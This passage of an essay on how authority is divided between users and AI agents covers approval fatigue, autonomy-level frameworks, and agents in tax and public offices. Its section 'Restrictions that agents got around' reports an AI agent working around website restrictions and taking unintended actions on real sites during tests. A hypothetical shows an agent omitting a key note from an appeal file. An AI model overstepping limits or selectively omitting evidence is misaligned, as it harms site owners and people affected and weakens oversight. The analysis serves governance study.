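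A user who trusts an agent because it has earned that trust should still stop a dangerous command, but a tired user will probably approve it. A company could distinguish the two by showing new and experienced users harmless imitations of dangerous commands during their own work, with their prior consent. The February study compares users by experience but includes no such commands, while the August test includes them but does not compare testers by experience.

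The February study also covers 998,481 actions by agents that other organisations had built on Claude. Claude itself classified the actions and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work and often undo it, so the irreversible share may be much higher in an office that sends out decisions.

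People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly makes up for the lower human involvement by stopping on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though some of those questions may have been unnecessary.

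### Proposals for dividing authority

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. Applied to the expense claim, they would look like this:

| User's role | How the claim gets filed |
|---|---|
| Operator | The employee files it and asks the agent for help, such as adding up the receipts. |
| Collaborator | She and the agent share the work, and she can take over any part of it. |
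| Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for her views, such as which project should pay. |
| Approver | The agent does everything and asks only before submitting the claim, or if it gets stuck. |
| Observer | The agent files the claim. She can read its log and switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. They consider the operator level suitable for high-stakes expert work and the approver level suitable for work with many small decisions. They leave open how users can avoid rubber-stamping the agent's requests, and how an agent can reliably identify which actions are important enough to need approval.

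They also want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover a particular set of tools and setting, so a company that connected its expense agent to the payroll system would need a new one. This protects well against boundary drift because it makes someone reconsider the level when the agent's powers grow. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives organisations a way to grade the risk of agents they build themselves. It adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

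The method Feng and colleagues suggest for measuring an agent's level of autonomy is less convincing. A tester first gives the agent no help, then adds more until it succeeds. But an agent that can't do the task alone could get the same level as one that stops because its developer made it ask. With a better model, the first agent might no longer need help, and would then run without the human involvement that the certificate was supposed to guarantee.

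Tomašev and colleagues start from the task instead. They mainly consider how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo the result, and how easily someone can check it. They would give agents standing permission for "routine low-stakes tasks", where a failure does little harm and is easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would have permission only while the task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a person approves.

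When a result is too hard to check, one proposal is to divide the task into smaller parts until each part can be checked. In an expense claim for a dinner, this works for adding up the receipts, but the purpose of the dinner stays just as hard to check however finely the company divides the claim.

An action may also be reversible for the organisation that takes it but not for the people it affects. The Australian government could cancel a Robodebt demand and refund the money, but it could not undo the months a family had spent without it. An organisation that treats a decision as reversible whenever it can correct its own records will classify too many decisions as safe.

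Under the DeepMind proposal, the person or agent delegating a task applies these tests. If the expense agent sends the hotel bill to a translation agent, it should grant only the access needed to translate the bill. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents competing on price may skip costly checks, so they want checks to be compulsory for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions. Someone outside the market would have to decide which kinds of task require them.

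They also warn that too many requests for approval make people stop paying attention. They propose letting tasks with little risk or uncertainty run smoothly and asking people for more effort, such as a written justification, when something unexpected happens. This approach fits the evidence from the 1,053 testers better than requiring a person to approve every action.

### Restrictions that agents got around

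All these arrangements assume that the agent stays inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports cases where Claude did not. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, and in some cases worked around restrictions. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

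The report does not give a rate for this behavior, but it does show that a capable agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. The four rule-makers in the expense example do not include the owner of a website. An agent can have its user's permission to browse and still violate a restriction that the owner set.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This restricts the model much more firmly than instructions do, but it also rules out useful tasks, such as filing an expense claim online.

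### Agents in public offices

Canada's government published a register of 409 of its AI systems in November 2025. The systems belong to 42 departments and agencies, range from early projects to tools in daily use, and include many kinds of AI besides agents. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and that the register systematically obscures the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require. A citizen may therefore learn that a department uses a tool, but not what its officials leave to the tool.

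Agents used only inside an office can still affect what it decides. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) discuss agents that compile evidence for policy documents or help with compliance. These agents have no formal decision-making power, but they make "discretionary micro-decisions" about what to include and how to present it.

Suppose HMRC uses an agent to prepare the file for the hospital patient's appeal. The agent includes the letter that gives her dates of admission and discharge, but leaves out a nurse's note that she was too confused to use a phone. An official who sees only the file may reasonably conclude that she could have asked someone to send her tax return. The agent's choice of what to include can therefore affect the outcome, even though an official decides the appeal.

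Published test results are little help to an office choosing an agent. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. They looked for benchmarks that use realistic public-sector tasks, set those tasks within a whole process, and report cost and fairness to different groups. None met all these criteria. An office could learn more by running an agent on its own closed cases and having experienced officials check what the agent left out.

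### When a machine can judge an excuse

For decades, machines could not have made the discretionary decisions that the law barred them from making, because nobody could break those decisions down into Luhmann's if-then steps. A language model can now read the hospital patient's letter, compare it with earlier tribunal decisions and give a reasoned view on whether her excuse is reasonable. Any legal requirement that an official decide must now be justified on the grounds that the machine makes too many errors, that nobody is accountable for its decisions, or that it has no legitimate authority to make them.

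Testing can show how often a system makes errors, but officials need testing too. A capable system might well be more consistent than officials. In Rhineland-Palatinate, officials put similar taxpayers in different risk classes, whereas one model could apply the same standard to everyone. But a model may also change its answer when the same facts are worded differently. HMRC could check for this inconsistency by giving officials and the model several versions of the same appeal.

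A perfectly consistent model can make fewer errors than officials overall and still treat one group much worse. Suppose officials wrongly reject 500 of 10,000 appeals, with the errors spread evenly, while a model wrongly rejects only 300. If 600 of the appeals come from people with a mental illness, who often have no hospital letter, the officials would wrongly reject 30 of them. The model wrongly rejects 240, eight times as many.

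The model's fault would be easier to correct, because one change to the software could help all 240 people, while retraining hundreds of officials takes years. But someone first has to count the group's errors separately. An appeal to the same model would probably repeat the mistake, so the reviewers have to be people or a quite different system. Human reviewers also need practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could do, so that they keep the skill to judge its work.

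Accountability is a weaker reason to require an official to approve every case. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", where a person has no real control over a decision but takes the blame for it. An official who signs hundreds of a model's decisions a day is in roughly that position. Taxpayers would be better off if HMRC accepted responsibility as an organisation, kept a record of how the model reached each decision, and paid for its mistakes.

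"Reasonable excuse" is a vague condition, but some answers are better in law than others. A model that made fewer errors than officials in applying it, and whose decisions remained open to a real appeal, would be hard to reject on principle. One objection is that Parliament left the meaning of those words to HMRC and the tribunals, not to the company that trained the model. But nobody voted for a particular official's understanding of them either, and a tribunal can correct a model's decision just as it can correct an official's.

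The power to reduce a penalty in "special circumstances" is different, because the law gives HMRC a choice and there may be no single right answer to measure errors against. Two officials could lawfully reach different results for the hospital patient. If a model always made the same reduction in cases like hers, it would turn that choice into a fixed policy that nobody had adopted. HMRC or Parliament could adopt such a policy openly, after debating how lenient it should be.
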